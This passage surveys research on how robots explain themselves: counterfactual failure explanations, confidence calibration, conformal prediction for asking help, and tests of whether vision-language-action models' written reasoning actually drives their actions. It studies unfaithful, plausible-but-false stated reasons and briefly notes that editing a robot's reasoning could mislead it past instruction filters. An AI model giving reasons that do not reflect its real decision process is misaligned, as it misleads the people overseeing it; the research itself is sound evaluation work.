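Counterfactuals can also explain why an action failed. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) had robots stack one cube on another. They first simulated 20,000 attempts, randomly varying the upper cube's position, the drop height and the cubes' colours. From these, their software learned a causal Bayesian network, a model of how the variables affect one another and how probable each outcome is. The network showed that position and height affected success but colour didn't.

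The software divides position and height into ranges. After a failure, it tries moving one variable into a neighbouring range, then combinations of two such changes, and so on, until the predicted chance of success is above 80%. This breadth-first search finds a solution with the fewest changes.

In one example, the robot dropped the cube from 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off centre. Lowering the drop by one range raised the predicted chance of success from 58% to 91%, so the software generated the explanation that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube one range closer to the centre would also have been enough, and the software chose height only because of the order in which it checked the variables. A robot could give both reasons, or just the one the listener can act on.

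The 58% success rate is also a problem for the explanation, because the same drop would have succeeded more often than not and this failure may have been bad luck. The abduction step requires inferring what happened to this particular cube, which the software doesn't do. It can estimate that a lower drop usually works, but it can't determine whether a lower drop would have worked this time.

Two real robots then made 180 attempts each. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro report that the simulation matched reality with 70% accuracy, and with 72% accuracy in a second task, dropping a ball into containers. These figures measure how closely the predicted success rates matched the real ones, not how often the explanations were correct. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, since the robots made only five attempts at each setting. But the largest errors were for high drops, where the real cubes fell off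 more often than predicted.

The method assumes that the network has the right causes and effects. In the second task, the software couldn't work out the direction of four links, so the researchers set the directions by hand. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends the method to predict failures and find corrections before the robot acts, even when the cause lies in an earlier action. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a newer system that reports the main cause of a failure, the value that cause had and a range of values that should work. Its developers have tried it on only one pick-and-place task and not yet on a real robot.

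### Simulating the alternatives

In traffic, it is hard to write down one fixed set of causes, because every driver reacts to the others. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses simulation to explain the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. Its system, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed, and checks which features of the traffic tend to occur together with the decision.

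In one scenario, the car merges onto a road after vehicle 3 stops to let it in. When a passenger asks, "What if vehicle 3 went straight?", CEMA looks for a simulation in which that happens and answers, "We would slow down and give way."

CEMA still identified the main causes when the researchers added more traffic, with up to 20 vehicles in one scenario. The researchers also had 200 people rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones written by other participants, and CEMA's scored at least as well. However, the participants who wrote explanations had only watched videos of the car. The raters judged how good the explanations seemed, so the study doesn't show that CEMA helps people predict what the car would do.

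CEMA needs a probabilistic model of the traffic. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) present a successor, AXIS, in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. AXIS uses a language model to query a simulator about, for example, what would happen if a vehicle turned or weren't there. The language model uses the results to choose its next query, for up to ten rounds, and then writes an explanation.

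The researchers tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios, and a sixth model scored the explanations. All five got higher correctness scores with AXIS than without the simulator. But this comparison favours AXIS, because the researchers picked its best explanation from all the rounds, based partly on the correctness scores.

The researchers didn't use prediction accuracy to choose AXIS's explanations, so the accuracy results are more informative. The explanations helped the scoring model predict a vehicle's goal for four of the five models. They helped it predict the next action for only two and made next-action predictions worse for the other three. The researchers still plan to test the explanations with people.

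### Wrong models, chance and other people

The robot may be right about what it would have done even if its model of the hospital is wrong. Suppose a blockage adds 300 seconds, not the 120 the robot assumed. The trip through A would have taken 360 seconds, so the robot's answer of 180 is wrong. But 25% is still the correct threshold, because the robot used 120 seconds when it made its choice. If the software uses a learned approximation of the policy instead of the policy itself, the threshold may be wrong too.

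Running the real controller in a simulator avoids that problem, but the simulated situation also has to be realistic. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains crashes by removing obstacles from a simulated scene and running the controller again. The method assumes that removing one obstacle doesn't affect where the others are. That assumption holds for parked beds, but not for a bed that a porter is pushing, because the bed would stop if the porter weren't there.

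Some policies choose partly at random. For example, a robot that usually takes the faster corridor might take A 14% of the time when its estimate is 40%, 50% of the time at 25%, and 86% of the time at 10%. No threshold guarantees a different choice, so the robot can only say that it would probably have taken A at 10%. To work out what it would have done on a particular trip, it needs the random numbers it used on that trip.

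A large collection of past trips can't replace this information. Suppose a robot arm has two ways of gripping a bottle, each of which fails 10% of the time. Switching grips would prevent every drop if the two grips fail on different bottles, but none if they fail on the same ones. Yang and colleagues show that records of what happened can't settle such questions, because each attempt reveals the result of only one action. The robot also has to make assumptions about why the grips fail.

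If a robot had acted differently, the people around it might have too. In CEMA's merging scenario, vehicle 3 stopped to let the car in and would probably have kept going if the car hadn't been there. The hospital robot's answer of 180 seconds could be wrong for the same reason, because a porter who saw the robot coming might have moved the bed. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) uses counterfactual simulation to find out which drivers influence each other, and evaluates the method on 3,396 scenes from real traffic.

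## How can a robot say how sure it is, and be right?

The hospital robot chose corridor B because it estimated a 40% chance that A was blocked. Suppose A is actually blocked on only 20% of trips. A then takes 60 + 0.2 × 120 = 84 seconds on average, 6 seconds less than B, so B was the wrong choice. The robot's answer was still faithful, because it did act on the 40% estimate, but that estimate was wrong.

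This can happen by chance. If A is really blocked 20% of the time, a robot that has checked it on only ten trips has a 12% chance of finding it blocked on four or more of them. "It was blocked on four of my ten trips" is therefore a better answer than "40%", because it shows the nurse how little evidence the robot has.

### Checking stated confidence against results

No single trip can show that 40% is wrong, because A will be either clear or blocked. The test needs many predictions. A robot's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition as

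$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here $C$ is the robot's stated confidence that it will complete a task, and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the robot states 80% confidence, it should succeed in 80% of those attempts.

Suppose the hospital robot states the chance that each delivery will arrive on time, and the hospital keeps count for 200 deliveries:

| Stated confidence | Deliveries | On time | Success rate | Gap |
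| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50 | 27 | 54% | 6 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |

The robot is overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between stated confidence and actual success rate, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (50 × 6 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 5) / 200 = 7.75 percentage points, or 0.0775. A reliability diagram plots success rate against stated confidence, and a calibrated robot's points lie on the diagonal.

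A low ECE doesn't make the numbers useful. Overall, 142 of the 200 deliveries arrived on time, so a robot that said "71%" before every trip would have an ECE of zero. But it would never warn the ward which deliveries were likely to be late. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

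The overconfident robot scores 0.196, and the one that always says 71% scores 0.206. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that the score is the sum of two parts. One measures miscalibration, and the other measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same stated confidence. The overconfident robot gets 0.007 from miscalibration and 0.190 from mixed outcomes, while the constant robot's score comes entirely from mixed outcomes.

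### What the robot is unsure about

A low confidence number is more useful if the nurse knows what the robot is unsure about. It may be unsure about the world, such as whether a bed is standing in corridor A. It can then go and look, or ask someone who has just walked through. It may be unsure about the instruction. "Take this to the ward" is unclear on a floor with two wards, and the robot can't find out which one the nurse meant by looking. Or it may be unsure whether it can do the task, such as pushing open a heavy fire door, in which case it needs someone to open the door rather than a clearer instruction.

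### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses unclear instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The system, KnowNo, uses a language model to propose actions and a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide whether to ask for help.

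The language model first writes several possible next actions and labels each with a letter. The software adds one more, "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because their length affects their probability.

These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo doesn't treat them as probabilities of being right. Engineers first collect past cases in which they know what the person wanted. For each case, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct option. They sort the error scores and take the one at position

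$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of past cases, $\epsilon$ is the error rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 cases and a 15% error target, 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, so they take the 18th smallest. If that error score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30.

Now a nurse hands the hospital robot a box and says, "Take this to the ward." The model gives these scores:

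| Option | Score | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ward 3 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Ward 4 | 0.37 | Yes |
| The pharmacy | 0.10 | No |
| Something else | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "Ward 3 or ward 4?" If ward 3 had scored 0.80, no other option could have reached 0.30, and the robot would have set off without asking.

The method works because, if the new case resembles the 20 old ones, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of 21 positions among them. The chance that it falls in one of the lowest 18 is 18/21, or about 86%, and whenever it does, the robot keeps the correct option.

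This argument holds even if the model's scores are poor. Poor scores lower the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over similar cases and doesn't apply to each one. The robot could be right 95% of the time about clear instructions and 60% of the time about vague ones and still meet the target if clear instructions were common enough. A nurse who gives a vague instruction can't assume the robot has an 85% chance of getting it right.

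The average is also taken over the different sets of past cases that could have been collected. With only 20 cases, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold that keeps the correct option in fewer than 72% of new cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have collected.

In a three-step task, a robot with an independent 85% chance of being right at each step would get all three right only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence of steps as one case and uses the lowest score that the correct option received at any step.

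The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the action, and that people answer its questions correctly. Most importantly, new cases must come from the same conditions as the old ones. If they don't, the robot may keep the correct option less often than promised, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns. Robots are especially prone to this. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in surroundings and operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift, and concludes that the guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is in use. In the hospital, opening a third ward might change conditions enough to break the guarantee.

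*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different use of the method, that when conditions change, the guarantee falls by no more than the size of the change. That size is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. A change of 10 percentage points would reduce 85% to 75% at worst. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that only changes in the robot's errors matter, so a robot that starts further from obstacles may keep its full guarantee. But someone has to measure the change, or the robot will go on reporting 85% in the third ward.

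### How well KnowNo worked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in 2023, using Google's PaLM 2 language model. In one task, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen moved or threw away objects. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, most probable first, until their combined scores reach a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods would choose equally good plans.

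| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, 75% | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

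KnowNo met its targets for choosing plans and asked for help less often than the simpler rule. It still asked in 92% of the sorting trials, often enough to frustrate users. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot couldn't always carry out the plan. A better language model might ask less often, but it wouldn't make the robot better at carrying out its plans.

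### Telling an unclear instruction from an inability

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) includes the robot's ability in the calculation. The robot arm's policy proposes ten movements. A second network predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. A vision-language model then scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep.

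If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movement, and it learns from the correction.

The scoring model was overconfident, especially when the proposed movements were alike. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, it favoured the right-hand hole if all ten movements went there, and ignored the chance that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by having the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each, before scoring the movements. Just telling it to reason step by step worked badly, and in some versions made the robot ask almost every time.

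When instructions were ambiguous, asking questions raised the robot's success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version. This is encouraging, but with 20 ambiguous trials per task, it amounts to three more successes. People also had to intervene less. In a task with a cup, they did so during 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the researchers counted each question-and-answer exchange as a single step.

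### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model has no list of options to score, so engineers must measure its confidence another way. For models that choose movements from bins, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen bins, or their equivalent, and checked whether the average matched the success rate. They tested four models on simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 attempts for each set of tasks.

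Before the robot moved, the average was often a poor guide. For the models followed through a task, it improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The late decline occurs because the probabilities describe the next movement, not the whole task. A robot that has already failed by knocking the bottle over may still assign a high probability to its next hand movement.

The wording of the instruction also affected the robot's confidence. Zollo and Zemel had a language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidence over all of them, while the robot still followed the original. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40% for one model, OpenVLA, with smaller and less consistent gains for the others. Averaging over time is riskier because, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out, it can hide a brief moment of uncertainty.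 For example, a robot that is unsure only during the second when it grips a glass may still have high average confidence for the whole task.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured how well confidence separates failures from successes. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On a real robot arm doing tasks held back for testing, simple summaries of the raw probabilities scored between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than guessing, so they gave no useful warning of failure. One reason is that a robot may be very unsure about movements that don't matter, such as whether to open or close an empty gripper on its way across the table.

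The researchers therefore trained a separate predictor on attempts with known outcomes. It learns to make each prediction match the one it makes a moment later, and only the last prediction has to match the actual result. One version, which had access to the model's internal state, scored 0.68 on the real arm's held-back tasks. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.215, compared with 0.288 for an earlier method with the same access. Half of the attempts in this data were failures, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the new method but better than the earlier one.

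Models that produce a smooth path have no such probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar the robot's situation is compared with successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. It trains a small network to predict random coin flips, one set for each moment in the demonstrations. When a situation occurs often, its flips average out and the network learns to predict something close to zero, while predictions for rare situations stay large. The average squared prediction is 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A simple curve, fitted to past successes and failures, then converts unfamiliarity into a probability of success.

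In simulation, this separated failures from successes with a score of 0.88. Always stating the average success rate had a much lower ECE, 0.017 against 0.062, but it couldn't separate failures from successes and scored 0.5. Huang and colleagues then simulated a robot that hands over briefly to an expert controller when its confidence is low. Handing over in 10% of attempts raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while choosing attempts at random, at a similar rate, raised it only to 89.7%. Handing over in 30% of attempts raised it less, to 92.0%. Huang and colleagues chose the 10% after looking at the whole of each attempt, which a working robot can't do.

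The results on a real arm are weaker than they first appear:

| Task | Successes | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the task's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the confidence remains informative on a real robot. But in each task it did no better than a constant estimate equal to the robot's success rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance. Still, if a robot's confidence is no more accurate than "I manage this about half the time", a person learns little from it about whether the robot will succeed with the towel in front of it.

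### Ways of showing uncertainty

A number is the most precise way to express confidence, and the only one the hospital can check against a table of results. Language models can produce such numbers on request, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this with all three methods it tested, perhaps because a model tends to justify an action it has already chosen. The numbers were still useful for ranking cases by certainty. Engineers would have to recalibrate them before a robot told a nurse it was 80% sure.

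Words are easier to take in than numbers but less exact. One nurse may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. A robot that uses such words should at least use each one for a fixed range of probabilities, so that people can learn what it means. Hesitation is even less exact. If the robot slows down at a junction, a visitor may think it is unsure of the route, but it could also be giving way or running out of battery. A question is clearer because it shows what the robot is unsure about and how to help. Knowing a robot's confidence may not, however, lead people to rely on it more sensibly.

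A robot that shares control with a person can also express uncertainty through movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* concerns robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, the robot infers which object the user wants, and the software blends the user's commands with the robot's. The robot exaggerates its movement away from the other objects to show which one it has settled on, and varies how much control it takes to show how confident it is.

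In the researchers' settings, the user has 60% of the control until the robot's confidence passes 0.6. If the arm is close to the object, the user's share then falls as confidence rises, to 40% at 0.8 and 20% at 1. The robot takes less control when the arm is further away. A user who feels the arm pulling harder can't tell whether the robot has become more confident or has just got closer. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, however unsure it is.

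Twenty people tried the system in a simulation with two objects close together. The researchers paused the simulation halfway and asked each person which object the robot predicted they wanted. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance and in 96% with moderately exaggerated movement. Stronger exaggeration raised this to 99%, but some people found it too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people used the joystick 27% less with legible assistance, although reaching the object took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

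These studies show that people can read the robot's belief from its movement, but not that they can read its confidence, because the rule for sharing control was the same in every condition. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. It would then move clearly towards the wrong object and leave the user with the least control when the user needs it most.

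### The cost of asking

A robot could avoid most mistakes by asking about everything, but people would soon stop using it. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score that balances the two:

$$U = \frac{\text{share of steps with correct help}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that is right 90% of the time but asks a question at every step scores 0.45, while one that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time with 0.67 questions per task and scored 0.52, lower than the 0.62 for never asking. That ranking is hard to accept when one possible mistake is putting a metal bowl in a microwave, because the score counts all mistakes as equally bad. It suits tasks in which a mistake is about as much trouble as a question.

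A robot that asks many questions may also be less of a burden than people would expect. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings, either by choosing what to tell it or by answering its questions. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the two. Answering questions took some effort, but when the robot asked, people felt less need to keep track of what it still didn't know.

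The hospital robot could weigh how much each answer would help against the interruption of asking for it. If it asks whether corridor A is clear, it can take A when the answer is yes and B when it is no. By its own estimate of a 40% chance that A is blocked, the trip would then take 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72 seconds on average instead of 90. Saving a robot 18 seconds hardly justifies interrupting a busy nurse. Asking which ward she meant is easier to justify. If a wrong guess wastes five minutes and the robot would guess wrong half the time, a ten-second question saves two and a half minutes on average, and the box may contain something a patient needs.

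## Are the reasons a robot gives the real ones?

If the hospital robot falsely says it took corridor B to avoid noise, an engineer can discover this by checking what its planner compared. But with a vision-language-action model, the reasoning it writes before it moves may be the only readable account of its decision.

### Faithful, plausible and useful reasons

A faithful reason reflects the process that produced the action, while a plausible one only has to be believable. The answer about noise is plausible but unfaithful. "I put the chance of a blockage at 40%" is faithful, even if a nurse who has never seen A blocked finds it hard to believe.

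A robot can also perform better when it writes out its reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call this functional reasoning in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* and point out that it needn't be faithful. Writing "the box is on the left" might help a robot find the box, even if the next sentence gives a false reason for picking it up.

A policy that reasons before acting can be written as

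$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ is the reasoning it writes and $a$ is its action. The last term contains $o$ as well as $z$, so the model can choose its movement straight from the camera image and ignore what it has written.

Foutter and colleagues describe a strict kind of faithfulness that rules this out. Each step of the reasoning depends only on the step before it, and the action depends only on the last step. If "keep to this lane" were changed to "turn right", the robot would have to turn right. Taken literally, this is too strict for a moving robot, because after writing "take corridor B" it would have to drive there without looking. A more realistic standard is that the written reasoning determines which corridor the robot takes, while the camera guides its steering.

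*Rationalization* (2017) introduced an early way to explain a program's actions in words, as if a person had performed them. The program played Frogger, a video game about crossing a busy road, and software translated the program's internal state and moves into sentences. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on explanations collected from people. They asked users how human-like and understandable its sentences were, how well they justified the move, and how much confidence they inspired. A sentence could score well on all four measures without reflecting how the program chose its move, so "rationalization" is an accurate term for the method.

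### Changing the words and watching the action

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers replace it with different text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. For example, an engineer could replace the hospital robot's "A is probably blocked, so take B" with "A is clear, so take A." If the robot still takes B, the written reasoning didn't determine its route.

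If the action does change, the cause may be the wording rather than the meaning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and subtract the effect of the rewording:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{new meaning}} - d_{\text{new wording}}$$

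Each $d$ is the distance between the new path and the original one. If reversing the meaning moves the hospital robot's path by 40 cm and rewording the sentence moves it by 30 cm, only 10 cm is due to the meaning.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also checked that replacing the text had no effect by itself. When they put each model's own reasoning back in by the same method, the result didn't change in any of 24 experiments.

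Their results for ORION, a self-driving model, show why these checks matter. In simulated traffic, ORION's words and actions agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation, and the two other models' words and actions agreed less overall. The researchers took a piece of reasoning that ORION had written before braking and inserted it when the car was on an empty road. On average, this shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and a single repeated word shortened it by 0.85 m. So adding text changed the plan, apparently regardless of what the text meant. Anyone who had only compared ORION's words with its driving would have judged it the most faithful of the three models.

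*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a result with the same problem for another driving model, Alpamayo-R1. When researchers disturbed the model's sensor input, its path changed 5.3 times as much when its reasoning also changed as when it didn't. But a large disturbance could change both the reasoning and the path without either causing the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving, finds that benchmarks usually score the driving without checking whether the reasoning is faithful, and recommends testing faithfulness by intervention.

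These tests also have limits. If the nurse says "ward 3" and the robot can see the sign for ward 3, it may go there whatever reasoning it gives. With a vaguer instruction, the reasoning might have mattered. A stated reason that does affect the robot's actions may also leave out other influences. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which unmentioned cues shifted language models' answers by up to 36%.

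### Do robot arms follow their own reasoning?

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a vision-language-action model, to write a short plan before each stage of a task. They tested it on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm didn't carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

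Wu and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but their measure also reflects how competently the robot acts. For example, a robot that reaches for the soup and knocks it over has given its real reason but lacked the skill to complete the action.

Their remedy is to have the model propose ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model looks for one that achieves the written step. This raised success on familiar tasks to 94–97%, and helped more when the robot had to combine skills in new ways. With a new camera angle and background, success was only 45%, still the best of the four methods tested. This method also makes the plan more faithful, because the written step now helps determine which movement the robot makes. But the predictions came from the same kind of simulator that ran the tasks, and a real robot would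 have to rely on less accurate ones.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) altered a robot's reasoning directly. They tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every ten movements, on ten LIBERO tasks all set in the same scene. The robot therefore can't tell from the camera image which task to do. The researchers changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 attempts under each condition.

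| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | What the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct reasoning while leaving the instruction wrong recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. The right goal appeared only in the reasoning, so the reasoning's content must have influenced the arm.

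But success remained 38.0 points below normal. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points because they expected the model to identify the object almost entirely from the reasoning. The actual gap shows that it didn't, although part of the gap may come from giving the model two contradictory texts. They also didn't test the wrong instruction without any reasoning, so some of the recovery may come from removing bad reasoning rather than supplying good reasoning.

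If people can correct a robot by editing its reasoning, they can also mislead it that way. Trinh and colleagues point out that safeguards such as filtering or confirming instructions don't check the reasoning. A hospital that lets staff edit a robot's reasoning would therefore have to control who can do so.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from DeepThinkVLA. The model's reasoning was often wrong, for example describing a pot in the gripper when the gripper was empty. They trained a second model to predict whether a piece of reasoning would be correct and to steer the wording when it looked doubtful. The share of correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69% to 90%, as judged by a vision-language model. But over 1,509 attempts at LIBERO tasks with altered lighting, textures and surrounding objects, the success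 rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning in a set of 100 attempts:

| Reasoning | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Intended actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the other versions differed significantly from the model's own reasoning, although a test of this size could miss a difference of up to about 10 points. The text had some effect, since the gripper's commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps, but the changes weren't in the direction the text indicated.

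Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning called for a grasp or a release, the gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, it moved by no more than 2 mm. Timing may explain part of this, since the arm may still have to reach an object before grasping it. Timing is a less convincing explanation for the releases, because when the reasoning called for one, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

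These two studies of DeepThinkVLA agree that its text affects its movements but seem to disagree about whether the text's meaning matters. Much of the difference probably comes from what other information the model had. When Trinh and colleagues restored the correct reasoning, the instruction was wrong and the scene allowed all ten tasks. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the model could succeed without its reasoning. Earlier measurements by Trinh and colleagues fit this explanation. Wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on the tasks that share a scene, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of LIBERO tasks, where the model depends less on language to identify the goal.

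This may not explain everything. Those losses average about 8 points across the four sets, whereas Karnik and colleagues' results suggest that false claims about objects change success by between −5 and +7 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Karnik and colleagues edited the text differently and used altered scenes.

Other models may behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which people's corrections to a model's reasoning raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. In another study, researchers gave the model GraspVLA reasoning that didn't match its instruction. It did the task described in the reasoning 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. A hospital therefore can't assume a result for one model holds for another. It should also test both clear and vague instructions, because a robot might depend on its reasoning for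 "take this to the ward" but not for "take this to ward 3."

### Reasoning in self-driving cars

The strongest evidence that the meaning of a robot's written reasoning can affect its actions comes from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that usually writes one sentence before planning a path. Its developers trained it specifically to make its words and actions match. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on an empty simulated road. Reasoning about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m, reasoning about a car shortened it by 0.39 m, and reasoning that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. When they inserted the reasoning about a car throughout a drive, the vehicle was 20 m behind its normal position after about six seconds.

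Alpamayo 1.5's words nevertheless matched its actions less often than ORION's did, partly because it often slowed to a crawl well before an obstacle and then kept writing that it should slow down. Words and actions can therefore disagree at a given moment even when the words influence the driving.

The simulator looked different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which may have made the model rely less on its cameras and more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

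Manalu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that reasoning and driving are only weakly connected. They tested ORION, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA. In one test, they removed objects the reasoning had cited, such as vehicles, from the camera images and let three of the models reason again. In another, changing the meaning of the reasoning had little effect on the path compared with blanking out the cameras.

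This conflicts less with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues than it seems to. Blanking the cameras removes nearly everything a driving model uses, so a sentence can have a comparatively small effect and still shift the car's behavior in the right direction. A passenger who hears "I'm slowing down for the pedestrian" might then be hearing a real but minor reason.

Karnik and colleagues tested whether correcting the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, makes it drive better. In one scene, its reasoning was to accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With the corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop, and the error in its predicted path fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

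Steering the model's reasoning raised the share of reasoning judged correct from 76% to 90%. In 300 simulated drives that the original model had handled badly, the collision rate fell significantly, from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which wasn't significant. These percentages correspond to 14 fewer collisions in those 300 drives and 6 more in the other 588. Correcting the reasoning may therefore help mainly when the model would otherwise drive badly.

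The researchers also measured how much the car slowed after statements in its reasoning that it should brake. The total reduction in speed nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s, but the number of such statements more than doubled, from 2,701 to 6,066. If the totals cover all the statements, as the description suggests, the car slowed by an average of only about 4 mm/s after each one. The fall in collisions is therefore better evidence than the braking figures that the reasoning matters.

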